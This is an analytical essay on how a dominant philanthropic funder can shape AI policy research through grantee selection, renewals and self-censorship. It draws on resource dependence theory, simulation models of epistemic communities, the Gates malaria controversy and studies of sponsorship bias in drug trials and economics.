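Influence without instructions can work through a funder's choice of grantees, through renewals, and through grantees' guesses about what the funder wants.

First, selection can make a funder's view more common among the groups it funds. Suppose 20 new groups apply to a foundation, ten that favor licensing the developers of powerful AI and ten that oppose it. The foundation's officers favor licensing. They try to judge only the quality of the reasoning, but people tend to find arguments for their own view more convincing, and the officers fund eight supporters and four opponents. Supporters now outnumber opponents two to one among the funded groups, though nobody has changed their mind.

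Renewals can have the same effect even if the first round is balanced. Suppose the foundation funds all 20 groups and later renews supporters 90 percent of the time and opponents 60 percent of the time. After three renewals, about seven supporters and two opponents remain. Renewals also affect who rises inside an organization. Jaquette notes that the people who bring in the most important resources gain the most say over its mission. If a researcher's pathogen work gets Larch's grant renewed, she is likely to become deputy director and hire people who share her interests, even though nobody at the foundation had an opinion about staffing.

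A funder can influence an organization's research before anyone applies for a grant, since a director who thinks the funder would dislike a project may never propose it. In July 2026 an adviser to large donors wrote that he had sat in strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of something they were considering. This is one person's recollection, and he runs a small fund and was arguing that donors should build up rival grantmakers. He works largely in global health, so the organizations may not have been AI policy groups. Asking the question is also ordinary prudence, and he does not report that anyone dropped a plan because of the answer. Still, organizations choose their topics in strategy meetings, so his account is some evidence that funders' tastes come up when they could matter most.

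Managers can also guess wrong about what a funder will support. Wry and colleagues point out that, in Pfeffer and Salancik's account, managers interpret their surroundings through their own training and experience, and can misread them. Coefficient Giving's staff, for example, might be happy to fund a paper that criticizes their priorities but never receive the proposal because the organization assumed they would reject it.

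### Tests on nonprofits

Researchers have cited resource dependence theory far more often than they have tested it. Wry and colleagues reviewed every study that cited the theory's founding book in 29 leading journals between 1978 and 2011, and found that the vast majority cited it only in passing, to acknowledge power or the outside environment. Tests of specific predictions about mergers, alliances, shared directors and the replacement of executives largely supported the theory.

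Davis and Cobb point out that the book's own evidence comes from data on whole industries, and a pattern across industries need not hold for the firms inside them. Pfeffer and Salancik reported that sharing directors with competitors was related to how concentrated an industry was, but US law has barred competitors from sharing directors since 1914. The data probably showed such ties only because the industry categories were so broad that one of them included both drug makers and paint makers.

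*How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility* (Choi, 2025) reviews several studies of nonprofit independence. Khieng and Dahles found that Cambodian nonprofits with diversified funding were less open to donor influence, and Mitchell found that US nonprofits with several revenue sources faced less outside control. Guo found that nonprofits more dependent on government money had less independent and less representative boards. These results fit the theory, but causation could run the other way, since managers who care about independence may work harder to find several donors. A study that relies on managers' reports will also miss any anticipation of funders' wishes that managers don't notice in themselves.

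Mission drift, an organization's gradual move away from its purpose toward whatever brings in money, is harder to measure than a board or a budget. Jaquette describes how it would work at a university that loses federal research money and turns to donors and out-of-state students. The offices that attract those people would gain influence over the mission, and their values may differ from the scientists'. A test would have to separate the new funders' influence from the effect of having less money for research.

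A larger body of work examines whether relying on one kind of money helps or hurts a nonprofit financially. Foster and Fine (2007), in *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, looked for US nonprofits, excluding hospitals and colleges, that had started in or after 1970 and reached $50 million in annual revenue by 2003. They found 144 and had solid financial data for 110. Roughly 90 percent of the 110 had one dominant type of funding, such as government money or corporate gifts, which supplied on average just over 90 percent of their revenue. Only two relied mainly on foundations. The 2024 article did the same analysis for 297 nonprofits that had started since 1990. Again, about 90 percent had a dominant type of funding, but for 33 of them, or 12 percent of those with a dominant type, it was large gifts from foundations and individuals.

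Both studies looked only at organizations that had grown large, so they can't show that concentration caused the growth. Kelley, Senbet and colleagues (2025), in *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding*, took a random sample of 175 smaller nonprofits in civil rights, the environment and youth services. They found that 74 percent got at least half their revenue from one category, and another 15 percent published too little information to classify. Excluding the unclassified nonprofits, the share is 87 percent, close to the figure for large nonprofits, although the threshold of half is looser than the 60 percent that the 2024 article used. If small nonprofits concentrate about as often as large ones, concentration doesn't explain much about which ones grow.

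Relying on one type of funding is different from relying on one funder. Foster and Fine interviewed the leaders of 21 of their nonprofits, and most relied on one type of money but on several payers. Population Services International, a global health group, got more than 90 percent of its revenue from the US Agency for International Development when it was a $4 million organization. By the time its revenue passed $200 million, most of it still came from governments, but the German, British and Dutch governments and the United Nations were also paying. An AI policy institute could similarly rely on several philanthropists, but this is difficult while one couple's fortune supplies about half of the field's money.

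Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, appeared in 2019. Mark Hager and ChiaKo Hung describe theirs in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*. Researchers variously find that diversification helps, makes no difference or hurts, partly because they measure different things, from revenue growth to survival. The other meta-analysis is *Does a More Diversified Revenue Structure Lead to Greater Financial Capacity*. Choi sums up both as finding that diversification has little or no effect on financial vulnerability.

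An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects. Among 11,335 emergency health and humanitarian nonprofits between 2003 and 2020, *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* found that diversification made finances worse. Choi followed nonprofits across the United States from 2004 to 2012 and found that diversified ones had steadier income in normal times, but this advantage shrank in the 2008 recession. In the group that includes public and social benefit organizations, where policy institutes probably belong, the advantage disappeared during the recession and diversification made income less steady afterward. An institute that replaces one donor with four may therefore gain little protection in a downturn if all four hold their wealth in AI shares.

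These financial results don't show whether a nonprofit is independent, because an institute can be financially healthy as a result of pleasing its only funder. Most of the studies also calculate the HHI over types of revenue instead of over funders. Larch's shares by type are 70, 15, 10 and 5 percent, which gives an HHI of 0.525. If seven foundations each gave $100,000 in place of the one that gives $700,000, the HHI by type would still be 0.525, but the HHI by funder, counting the individual donors as one, would fall to 0.105.

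Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016), in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*, used tax data on 103,701 nonprofits to calculate the index from three, four, seven and thirteen revenue streams, then used each version to predict financial stability and growth. The versions with fewer streams often made the relationships look weaker than they were. Even the thirteen-stream version groups revenue by type rather than by funder, so for Larch it would put the foundation's grant and the chip maker's gift on the same line.

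The closest test of dependence on a single funder is *The crowding‐out effect within government funding*, which followed US international development nonprofits from 1995 to 2014. Those that got more from their main government funder got significantly less from other government funders. If the same holds for foundations, dependence could reinforce itself, because each increase from the main funder would make others less likely to give. It is also possible that nonprofits turn to their main funder after others leave. Grantees that cap Coefficient Giving's share of their budgets would show the reverse pattern, because raising more from other funders lets them accept more from Coefficient Giving.

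### From concentrated funding to captured research

Critics of concentrated funding often go straight from a funder's share to the claim that it has captured the research, meaning that researchers reach certain conclusions because they suit the funder. The full argument needs five premises:

1. One funder supplies most of the organization's money.
2. The organization could not replace that money.
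3. The funder cares what the research concludes, and the organization knows roughly what it would like.
4. The organization changes its work to fit.
5. The changes reach its conclusions as well as its choice of topics.

Grant records can show what share of an organization's funding comes from one funder, at least when the organization publishes amounts. They are much less useful for judging whether anyone would replace that money. The best evidence would come from organizations whose main funder has already left, such as those in the areas that Good Ventures stopped funding. Researchers could count how many found new donors within a year or two and measure how much they had to shrink.

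Whether a funder has a stake in the conclusion depends on the question. A chip company gains from a report against export limits even if the report is wrong. A foundation that uses research to choose its grants has reason to want the true answer, because a flattering one would lead it to waste money. That reason is weaker when the research threatens the foundation's whole purpose. For example, officers who have spent years funding work on engineered pathogens would not welcome a finding that AI adds little to the danger.

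Most of the evidence that dependence changes an organization's work comes from the studies Choi reviews, which cover donors' influence and boards but not the content of research. Comparisons of sponsored and independent studies could show whether the changes extend to research conclusions.

The conclusion can be unlikely even when each premise is likely. If each of the five premises has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 33 percent. An agenda effect doesn't need the last premise, so its chance is 41 percent.

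The main reply is that the funder may have chosen organizations that already agreed with it. Foster and Fine found that large nonprofits tend to grow on money from funders whose interests fit their mission, and Kelley and colleagues found the same among small ones. Both findings support the idea that such matching is normal. Civil rights groups, for example, rely mainly on foundation grants because foundations will pay for advocacy that governments and companies seldom support.

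This is a good reply to the charge that an organization sold its conclusions, and it may well be true of most grants in AI policy. It is less reassuring to an official who wants independent advice. Suppose a foundation funds only institutes that favor licensing, and she receives eight reports in favor. She would have received the same eight reports if the case for licensing were weak, so she can learn almost nothing about the strength of that case from the number of reports.

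The reply also explains only why grantees agree with their funder when the first grant arrives, and researchers keep learning after that. Suppose Larch's staff sincerely favored licensing when the foundation found them, and two years later one of them discovers that licensing in another industry mostly protected the established firms. If she hesitates to publish because the grant is up for renewal, dependence on the funder is preserving an agreement that selection produced.

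Separating a grant's influence from its recipients' original views requires knowing what they thought before they got the money. The cleanest design compares applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed. If 60 percent of each group favored licensing when they applied, and three years later 80 percent of the winners and 65 percent of the others did, the winners' extra 15 points would be an estimate of the grant's influence, and the 60 percent would reflect their original views. With 20 organizations in each group, the standard error would be about 14 points, so the difference could easily be chance. A study would need roughly 135 in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. AI policy probably has too few organizations for that, but fellowship programs come closer. At GovAI's 2025 intake of more than 70, two years of fellows and a similar number of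 near misses would be about enough. Even then, fellows might change their minds because of what they were taught rather than because of the money.

A change in the funder's views would help distinguish selection from influence with far fewer cases. If a foundation turned against licensing, grantees it had chosen only because they already agreed with it would keep their position and risk losing their grants, while grantees under its influence would begin to shift toward its new position. New evidence might have persuaded both the foundation and its grantees, so a study would have to account for that, for instance by checking whether institutes with other funders shifted at the same time.

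Neither design would detect a project that nobody proposed. To find those, an outside researcher would have to promise staff anonymity and ask which topics they had considered and dropped, and why. Asking the same questions at institutes with many funders would show how much of this is normal, since every institute abandons most of its ideas.

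## Models of how funders affect the range of views in a field

Epistemic diversity is the range of questions, methods and starting assumptions among those who study a subject. It describes a field rather than a single organization, so ten institutes can each publish whatever they like and together still cover only two of the views an official ought to hear. Funders can cause or prevent this. Philosophers of science have tried to work out when each happens by simulating research communities on a computer.

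### Why a field may need disagreement

A flawed 1954 study by Palmer convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and the field settled on acid as the cause of ulcers. Researchers held to the acid theory until Warren and Marshall published their work on bacteria in 1983. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, use the case to explain why a field needs transient diversity, a period in which researchers try several theories before agreeing on one.

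The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled this problem in 2007 and 2010. Researchers in his model choose between two treatments. They know that treatment A works half the time, but they know only that treatment B is either slightly better or slightly worse. B is in fact better. Each researcher starts with a random degree of confidence in B, uses whichever treatment she thinks is better, and updates her confidence based on her own results and those of the colleagues she talks to. If everyone comes to prefer A, nobody tests B again, and the field permanently keeps the worse treatment.

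A small example shows how that can happen. Four researchers know that treatment B works either 60 or 40 percent of the time. B is in fact the better treatment, and each researcher is 60 percent confident of this. Each success multiplies the odds in B's favor by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Each researcher treats ten patients. If they pool their 40 results, all four drop B if they count 19 successes or fewer, which happens about 7 percent of the time. If each sees only her own ten patients, she has a 17 percent chance of dropping B, but the chance that all four drop it is less than one in a thousand. Those who continue with B can persuade the others to return to it when they share results later.

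Zollman concluded that communities whose members communicate less can be more reliable, though slower. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) narrows that result to hard problems. With six researchers running 1,000 trials a round, the less connected group did only about 2 percentage points better when the better option worked 51 percent of the time, and no better when it worked 53 percent of the time. The advantage grew when each researcher had less data. Rosenstock and colleagues advise against cutting communication, but they accept that a temporary spread of opinion helps, because that result holds across many models.

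Disagreement also has drawbacks. Researchers who test worse options spend time and money on them, and in some models the two camps never reconcile. Wu and O'Connor therefore look for ways to get enough diversity without too much. One they favor is a central funder, which could give most of its money to the most promising theories and smaller amounts to unpopular ones. They think this is easier in a field with one or a few big funders than in a field with many, because someone can see the field as a whole. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin simulated a central funder and found that choosing partly at random did significantly better than peer review when there was a lot to explore.

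Concentrated funding could widen the range of views in a field, but only if the funder were willing to pay regularly for work that its own staff think is probably mistaken.

### A sponsor that corrupts nobody

In 2017 the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modeled how a sponsor can narrow a field without bribing researchers or altering their results, a process they called industrial selection. Their real-world example was a class of heart drugs. Some researchers measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats and found that they did so very well. Others later counted deaths and found that the drugs were killing patients. Companies had funded the first kind of study but not the second, as Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner explain in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018).

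In the model, each researcher has her own method, and some methods lead to the truth more often than others. The sponsor funds researchers whose methods tend to produce results it favors, and the money lets them publish more. Researchers also retire, and the most productive researchers have the most influence on who replaces them.

In a hypothetical example, 20 researchers study a drug that does not save lives. Ten measure heartbeats, and 70 percent of their studies favor the drug. The other ten count deaths, and 20 percent of their studies favor it. Each researcher publishes two studies a year until a sponsor triples the heartbeat group's output. New researchers choose between the two methods in proportion to how much the previous generation published with each.

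| Stage | Measure heartbeats | Count deaths | Studies a year | Favor the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sponsor | 10 | 10 | 40 | 45% |
| Sponsor arrives | 10 | 10 | 80 | 58% |
| One generation later | 15 | 5 | 100 | 65% |
| Two generations later | 18 | 2 | 112 | 68% |
| Sponsor leaves | 18 | 2 | 40 | 65% |

In this example, the literature went from leaning against the drug to clearly favoring it, although no researcher changed her method or hid a finding. It still favored the drug after the funding ended.

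Holman and Bruner's simulations, also with 20 researchers, gave a similar result even when the sponsor's support was modest. The sponsor's power grew with the variety of methods in the community, because it had a wider range of researchers to choose from. This complicates Zollman's lesson that diversity protects a field from premature agreement.

In their model, an independent agency that rewards merit increased the sponsor's influence. In the example above, such an agency would see six studies a year from each heartbeat researcher and two from each of the others, so it would fund the heartbeat researchers again. The agency could undo the sponsor's influence by ignoring sponsored work when judging applicants, but only if it knew which work was sponsored.

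One weakness of the model is its assumption that the sponsor knows every researcher's leanings in advance. Other modelers removed this assumption in 2023, simulating 100 researchers and a sponsor that had to learn from results whom to fund. The sponsor still shifted the consensus. When they added a second funder that chose at random, the sponsor could win over only communities with more varied methods.

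A sponsor can also choose which topics to fund. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher whose work on asbestos was sound, because evidence of another cause of lung cancer was useful to cigarette makers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) applies this idea of "industrial distraction" to technology companies, which can shift blame from a product's design to its users. An AI company that paid for good research on how criminals misuse chatbots would add to knowledge but also draw attention away from how it builds its chatbots.

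Philanthropic foundations can select in the same way. Suppose half the researchers in a field estimate AI's dangers from scenarios and expert forecasts, and half from records of past incidents. The first group will usually find more danger, because incident records don't include catastrophes that have never happened. A foundation worried about catastrophe may consider that a good reason to fund the first group, and it may be right. An AI company might prefer to fund the second group for reasons that also sound respectable. Either funder would change the balance of published findings without influencing any author.

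The effect isn't always harmful. If the sponsor in the table had tripled the output of the researchers who counted deaths, the share of studies favoring the drug would have fallen from 45 to 33 percent, and researchers would have reached the correct conclusion sooner. Selection increases the share of studies that use the funder's preferred method, so a field with one dominant funder depends heavily on that funder's judgment of methods.

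A researcher can therefore also truthfully deny being influenced by a funder. Harvard nutrition researchers who took sugar industry money said it made no difference to their work. Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* points out that the industry could still shape the evidence by paying people who already blamed fat for heart disease.

### Real results, chosen by an advocate

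Weatherall and colleagues added officials to Zollman's model. The officials update their beliefs correctly but do no research of their own, and each listens to a few scientists. They also added a propagandist, who sees every result and, without fabricating any, passes on only those that favor the worse option.

Suppose treatment B works either 55 percent of the time, which would make it the better treatment, or 45 percent. The true rate is 55 percent, but two officials each start out giving that a 25 percent chance. Twenty scientists treat ten patients each. Fifteen of them each see six successes and the other five each see four, which is close to what chance would produce. The first official reads all twenty studies, and her confidence that B is better rises to 95 percent. The second hears directly from two of the fifteen scientists, and a lobbyist sends him the five contrary studies. His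 confidence falls to 9 percent, even though all the studies are honest and he reasons correctly from the ones he sees.

In the simulation, scientists often agreed on the truth while officials became almost certain of the opposite. Officials did better when they listened to more scientists. They also did better when each study was larger, because large studies rarely point the wrong way by chance. Hiring more scientists did not generally help if each official still listened to the same number, since a bigger field produces more misleading results for the propagandist to collect. Long scientific debates could also hurt officials by giving the propagandist more time, so the disagreement that helps researchers in Zollman's model can mislead the people they advise.

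Selecting results was often more effective than paying for research, and it is cheaper and harder to detect. It also doesn't require bad faith. Weatherall and colleagues simulated a journalist who always reported one result from each side, and officials who relied on that journalist learned the truth more slowly than officials who saw two results picked at random. An AI policy group that sends a congressional office five papers makes the same kind of selection, regardless of who funds it. In *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, Schöppl (2025) simulated sponsors who steer scientists toward uninformative experiments and sponsors who hide unwelcome results, and concluded that both are a plausible threat even under very optimistic assumptions.

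### What the models leave out

Weatherall and colleagues present their model as a description of what could happen, and rely on historians' work on the tobacco industry for evidence that it did. AI policy has no comparable archive of internal documents, and the models alone cannot show that the same thing is happening there.

The models also assume that every question has a right answer and that anyone can compare one trial with another. No one can run repeated trials of licensing AI developers, and part of the disagreement over licensing is about how much innovation to give up for safety, which more data would not settle. As Wu and O'Connor acknowledge, the researchers in these models choose from a fixed list of options. A funder's largest effect on policy research may be on which options anyone thinks of.

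The sponsor in these models wants a particular answer whether or not it is true, which fits a company better than a foundation. But in the heart drug example, a foundation that sincerely preferred the heartbeat method would have produced the same table, because the calculation does not depend on the sponsor's motive.

The size of the effect is also unknown. It depends on how much methods in AI policy differ and how much a grant raises an institute's output, and work by Rosenstock and colleagues suggests that a modest change in such numbers can make an effect vanish. Under the selection model, the mix of views among AI policy researchers should change mainly because some organizations grow and others shrink, while few individuals change their minds. Researchers could test this prediction with ten years of staff lists and publication records.

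### The malaria complaint

Malaria research became dependent on one funder two decades ago. In the late 1990s the world spent as little as $84 million a year on it. The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation put in about $1.2 billion between 2000 and early 2008, or roughly $150 million a year. If everyone else kept spending at the old rate, the foundation supplied nearly two thirds of the total.

In late 2007 Arata Kochi, the World Health Organization's malaria chief, complained in a memo to his director general that many leading malaria scientists now belonged to a "cartel" in which each one's funding was linked to the others'. He wrote that it was getting hard to find independent reviewers because these scientists all had an interest in protecting one another's work. He also called the Gates Foundation's decisions a closed process, accountable to nobody outside the foundation. The New York Times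 obtained the memo, and *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008) describes the dispute.

Kochi's main example was a plan to give infants an older malaria drug, Fansidar, at their routine vaccinations. Early studies found about 25 percent fewer malaria cases. But each dose protected for only a month, the drug can in rare cases cause fatal reactions, and resistance to it was spreading. Kochi wrote that when WHO staff raised doubts, scientists backed by the foundation responded with "intense and aggressive opposition".

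Tadataka Yamada, the foundation's head of global health, answered that the foundation did not hold scientists captive and encouraged outside review. A WHO spokeswoman said that the memo was one department's view and that the committees setting WHO policy also included people without Gates money. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert in Ottawa, agreed with Kochi about the groupthink but blamed one domineering official at the foundation rather than its money.

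Kochi also had a stake, because he was defending his agency's authority over malaria policy. The WHO recommended the infant treatment in 2010 for parts of Africa with substantial malaria and limited drug resistance, so the foundation's scientists may have been right about the drug. That doesn't answer his complaint about reviewers, because a closed group of reviewers that was right in this case could still be unable to notice its mistakes in others.

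Grant data fit part of his account. McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009), in *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health*, analyzed 1,094 grants worth $8.95 billion and found that 20 organizations shared 65 percent of the money. Recipients of large malaria grants objected, in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, that the analysis left out the groups to which the 20 passed money on. The objection is fair about the number of people doing the work but weaker about the range of views, because the main recipients still choose their partners.

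There is better evidence that the Gates Foundation changed the research agenda. After Bill and Melinda Gates called for eradicating malaria in 2007, the foundation put much of its emphasis on vaccines that stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease, according to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*. People who got such a vaccine could still fall ill. The shift followed openly from the donors' goal.

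Critics in another field have made a charge closer to Holman and Bruner's model. *Lessons Learned From Successful Papanicolaou Cytology Cervical Cancer Prevention* repeats Kochi's warning and accuses a Gates-funded alliance of unfair comparisons. The alliance's studies tested Pap smears in laboratories in developing countries, but sent the rival test to reference laboratories in America or Europe. The charge comes from supporters of Pap smears, so it warrants the same caution as Kochi's.

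Malaria research also shows why counting the views in a field can mislead. Drug makers had largely abandoned the disease before the foundation began funding work on it. The foundation's money may have paid for more lines of research than existed before, while making the field's priorities more uniform. Coefficient Giving has probably had both effects on AI safety.

### Criticism in research on existential risk

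The best-known complaint of this kind near AI policy concerns existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a few contested philosophical assumptions dominated the field, and that it should include other approaches and more democratic judgment. In a post published with the paper, they said some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear that criticism would lead to a loss of funding from organizations such as Coefficient Giving. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether this fear was justified.

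Their account is evidence that researchers were afraid, but much weaker evidence of what any funder would have done. Colleagues may also have advised against publishing because they thought the arguments were poor. Such mixed motives are hard to separate, even for the people who have them. The paper was published, but there is no record of any papers that the same fear may have stopped.

### One large grantmaker or several

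The adviser who recalled organizations asking what Coefficient Giving would think argued in the same July 2026 post that two Coefficient Givings would be better than one twice as big. He thinks many of its grantees could not replace it as their main funder, so one program officer's mistake can close an organization. A scandal or a loss of wealth could hit a whole field at once, as the FTX Foundation's collapse did in 2022, even though the foundation supplied a fairly small part of the money. Smaller funders also tend to follow the dominant funder's choice of causes and organizations, so if it never evaluates some work, other funders may not either.

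He acknowledges his own conflict of interest and sets out the objections. The most serious is the unilateralist's curse: when several funders can each act alone, a harmful project gets funded if the most optimistic of them supports it. Suppose each funder backs 70 percent of good projects and mistakenly backs 5 percent of harmful ones, and the funders' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded |
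|---|---|---|
| One funder | 70% | 5% |
| Five funders, any one can act alone | 99.8% | 23% |
| Five funders, two must agree | 97% | 2% |

He replies that there would be fewer than fifteen large funders, that they could share information, and that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. But even with only fifteen such funders acting alone, a harmful project would find a backer 54 percent of the time. His point about sharing information is much stronger, since five funders who wait for a second opinion do better than one funder on both counts. But a project that only one funder appreciates then gets nothing, and supporting such projects is a large part of the reason for wanting several funders.

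Duplicated effort is a smaller problem. Two funders sometimes make large grants to fill the same gap, and avoiding this takes staff time. But some of the duplication provides the second opinion that makes the last row of the table possible.

Grantmakers are scarce, and a new foundation may hire them away from an existing one. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving's AI teams said that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that when they hire one fewer, the money usually goes unspent for another year. The adviser suggests expanding existing mid-sized funders instead of starting new ones. He also doubts that any large funder can more than double its giving in a year, which would leave much of the new AI money unspent. That looks too pessimistic for AI, where Coefficient Giving's commitments for safety and security are on course to almost triple in 2026.

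The shortage of grantmakers also depends on the work. A part-time recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked how Coefficient Giving could be so short of people when his fund's temporary recruits directed millions of dollars after a month or two. Coefficient Giving's side replied that its staff spend much of their time designing organizations that don't exist yet and finding founders for them, which takes far more knowledge than judging applications. New funders could probably start by judging applications.

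The table also assumes that funders make errors independently. If five foundations hire people with the same training who trust the same experts, they will approve and reject the same projects, and every row will show the same result as the first. The adviser replies that there is plenty of talent outside the current circle, including some of the 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. Many of those professionals could judge a malaria program, but few have worked on AI policy. Coefficient Giving says it often hires generalists straight from university, which should widen the pool, though a reader of its recruitment post noted that all four people it gave as examples had gone to Harvard or Oxford. A second large foundation with staff from the same circle would protect grantees if one donor's fortune were lost, but it would share most of the first foundation's blind spots.

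## Comparisons of sponsored and independent research

The models of selective funding show how money could bias a field's findings. Researchers test whether this happens by collecting studies of the same subject, sorting them by who paid, and comparing the results. Most of this work is on medicine, where companies have a clear stake in the results and there are enough studies to compare.

### Drug trials

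In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 medical articles on sponsorship and surveyed how readers react to conflicts of interest. They write that industry-sponsored studies are 1.4 times more likely to report significant findings that benefit the sponsor, but this overstates their result, which is an odds ratio of 1.39. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If half of independent studies favor a drug, an odds ratio of 1.39 means that 58 percent of sponsored studies do, whereas 1.4 times the probability would mean 70 percent.

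| Kind of study | Odds ratio | Sponsored studies that favor the sponsor, if half of independent ones do |
|---|---|---|
| Observational studies | 22.4 | 96% |
| Cost-effectiveness studies | 2.09 | 68% |
| Meta-analyses of meta-analyses | 1.37 | 58% |
| Randomized trials | 1.26 | 56% |
| All combined | 1.39 | 58% |

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, found a somewhat larger gap. Its *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017, covers 75 papers. Sponsored studies of drugs and devices had favorable results 1.27 times as often as other studies and favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of independent studies had favorable results, for example, about 64 percent of sponsored ones would. The two pools probably overlap a good deal, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

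The reviewers also found no difference between sponsored and other studies on the standard checks for bias, except that sponsored studies more often properly concealed from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. A reader who judged each study by its methods would therefore have missed the problem. Conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies, although this finding rests on only six papers. The mismatch is a concern for policy work because officials often read only the conclusions.

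Neither pool separates sponsors' influence on results from their choice of which drugs to test, because a company might sponsor trials only of drugs it has good reason to think work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same drugs with different sponsors. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials of it against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. In three trials of the same two drugs with other funding, Effexor did better in one. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its maker was involved than when it was tested against the same rivals without the maker.

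Oostrom also found that companies tend to test better drugs and to compare them with weaker rivals, so a simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials mixes these choices with any effect of sponsorship on the results.

Most of the 49 percent gap arose after the trials were over. Patients, doses and trial lengths were similar regardless of who funded the trial, but trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, though other transparency norms changed around the same time. Much of the bias in drug trials thus resembles that of the lobbyist in the earlier model, who passes on real results but only the helpful ones.

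### Central banks and government spending

In economics, which is closer to policy analysis, *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) examined 54 studies of quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds on a large scale to support the economy. Every paper by central bank researchers found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the papers by academics. Papers written entirely by central bankers also put the peak effect on output about 0.7 percentage points higher, and the average across all the studies was 1.6 percent. The gap remained among published papers alone and after controlling for the type of economic model.

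Central bank economists work for the institution whose policy they are judging, which is a stronger tie than a grant. Fabo and colleagues found that authors whose estimates were one standard deviation larger later rose by about half a rank more, such as halfway from economist to senior economist. In a survey of research heads at 24 central banks, 59 percent said that management always or often reviews papers before release. The German Bundesbank, whose leaders publicly opposed the bond buying, is an exception. Its researchers found smaller effects than academics did, though there were too few papers to be confident.

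Selection could explain much of this too. Economists who believe in policy intervention may be more likely to join a central bank, and skeptics may be more likely to join the Bundesbank. Fabo and colleagues say they have no direct evidence on this. They also did not find that researchers were more optimistic about their own bank's program than about another bank's, although few papers allowed that test. Academics are also an imperfect benchmark, since they need publications and journals prefer strong results.

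The size of the gap is in dispute. Weale and Wieladek showed in 2022 that some of the results lose statistical significance when extreme estimates are given less weight. The original team replied in *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence* that most of the extreme estimates come from influential central bank papers in respected journals, so there is no reason to downweight them.

The other comparison is much weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Asatryan, Havlik and colleagues (2020) studied the fiscal multiplier, the change in output for each dollar of extra government spending or tax cuts, in *Biases in fiscal multiplier estimates*. A large multiplier is an argument for more spending, so governments might like research that finds one. Barrios and colleagues cite the paper as showing that multiplier estimates from government-financed projects are 33 percent larger, but that figure matches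 the difference for studies with a project grant from any source, 0.28 on an average multiplier of 0.85.

The picture changes once one looks at who gave the grants:

| Source of grant | Difference from studies with no grant |
|---|---|
| National science agency | +0.54 |
| National central bank | +0.28 (borderline) |
| Government or ministry | +0.10 (not significant) |
| European Commission | +0.10 (not significant) |
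| Foundation or research institute | −0.36 |

The clearest effect appears in grants from science agencies, where academic reviewers usually have a strong say. If officials were paying for large multiplier estimates, one would expect it to be clearest in grants that came directly from ministries. Only 30 of the 104 studies reported a grant, so each row is based on a handful of papers. Asatryan and colleagues see "only weak support" for the idea that donors' interests matter, which is more cautious than their 2019 working paper, where they presented the evidence as consistent with that idea.

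Their evidence on the economists' own views is stronger. Economists who favored free markets reported multipliers about 0.1 to 0.2 lower than those who favored government action, and economists from countries with large governments tended to report higher ones. This pattern was much weaker among teams with authors from several countries. The foundation row in the table may therefore reflect which economists the foundations chose.

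### How much freedom the method leaves

Sponsorship seems to matter least in randomized trials, and Barrios and colleagues suggest this is because researchers have to register a trial and follow an accepted protocol, which leaves them few choices once they have the data. Researchers have more room to make defensible choices that favor the sponsor in observational studies, where they decide which patients to compare and which differences to adjust for, and in cost-effectiveness studies, where they decide which costs to count and for how long.

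The ordering in their table fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the four groups cover different drugs and sponsors. The odds ratio of 22.4 is also so far from the others that it is probably weak evidence about observational research in general.

Fiscal multipliers are a useful check on the explanation. Economists have great freedom in how they estimate them, and published estimates run from about −0.2 at the fifth percentile to 2.3 at the ninety-fifth, yet the evidence of funding bias was weak. Freedom makes bias possible, but someone also has to want a particular answer and be able to reward it, and central banks meet both conditions better than a science agency does.

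Policy analysis leaves researchers more freedom than any of these methods. Suppose a fictional Larch Institute estimates what export limits would cost chip makers by multiplying three uncertain numbers, each with defensible values up to 25 percent above or below its middle value. A researcher who takes the top value each time gets nearly double the middle estimate (1.25³ = 1.95), and one who takes the bottom value gets 42 percent of it. The high estimate is more than four times the low one, yet no reviewer could point to an unreasonable step in either. Larch's researchers also choose which costs and benefits to leave out, and how to weigh lost sales against security.

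Larch also does not have to register its projects, so its director can drop a draft that is unfavorable to a donor without anyone outside the organization knowing.

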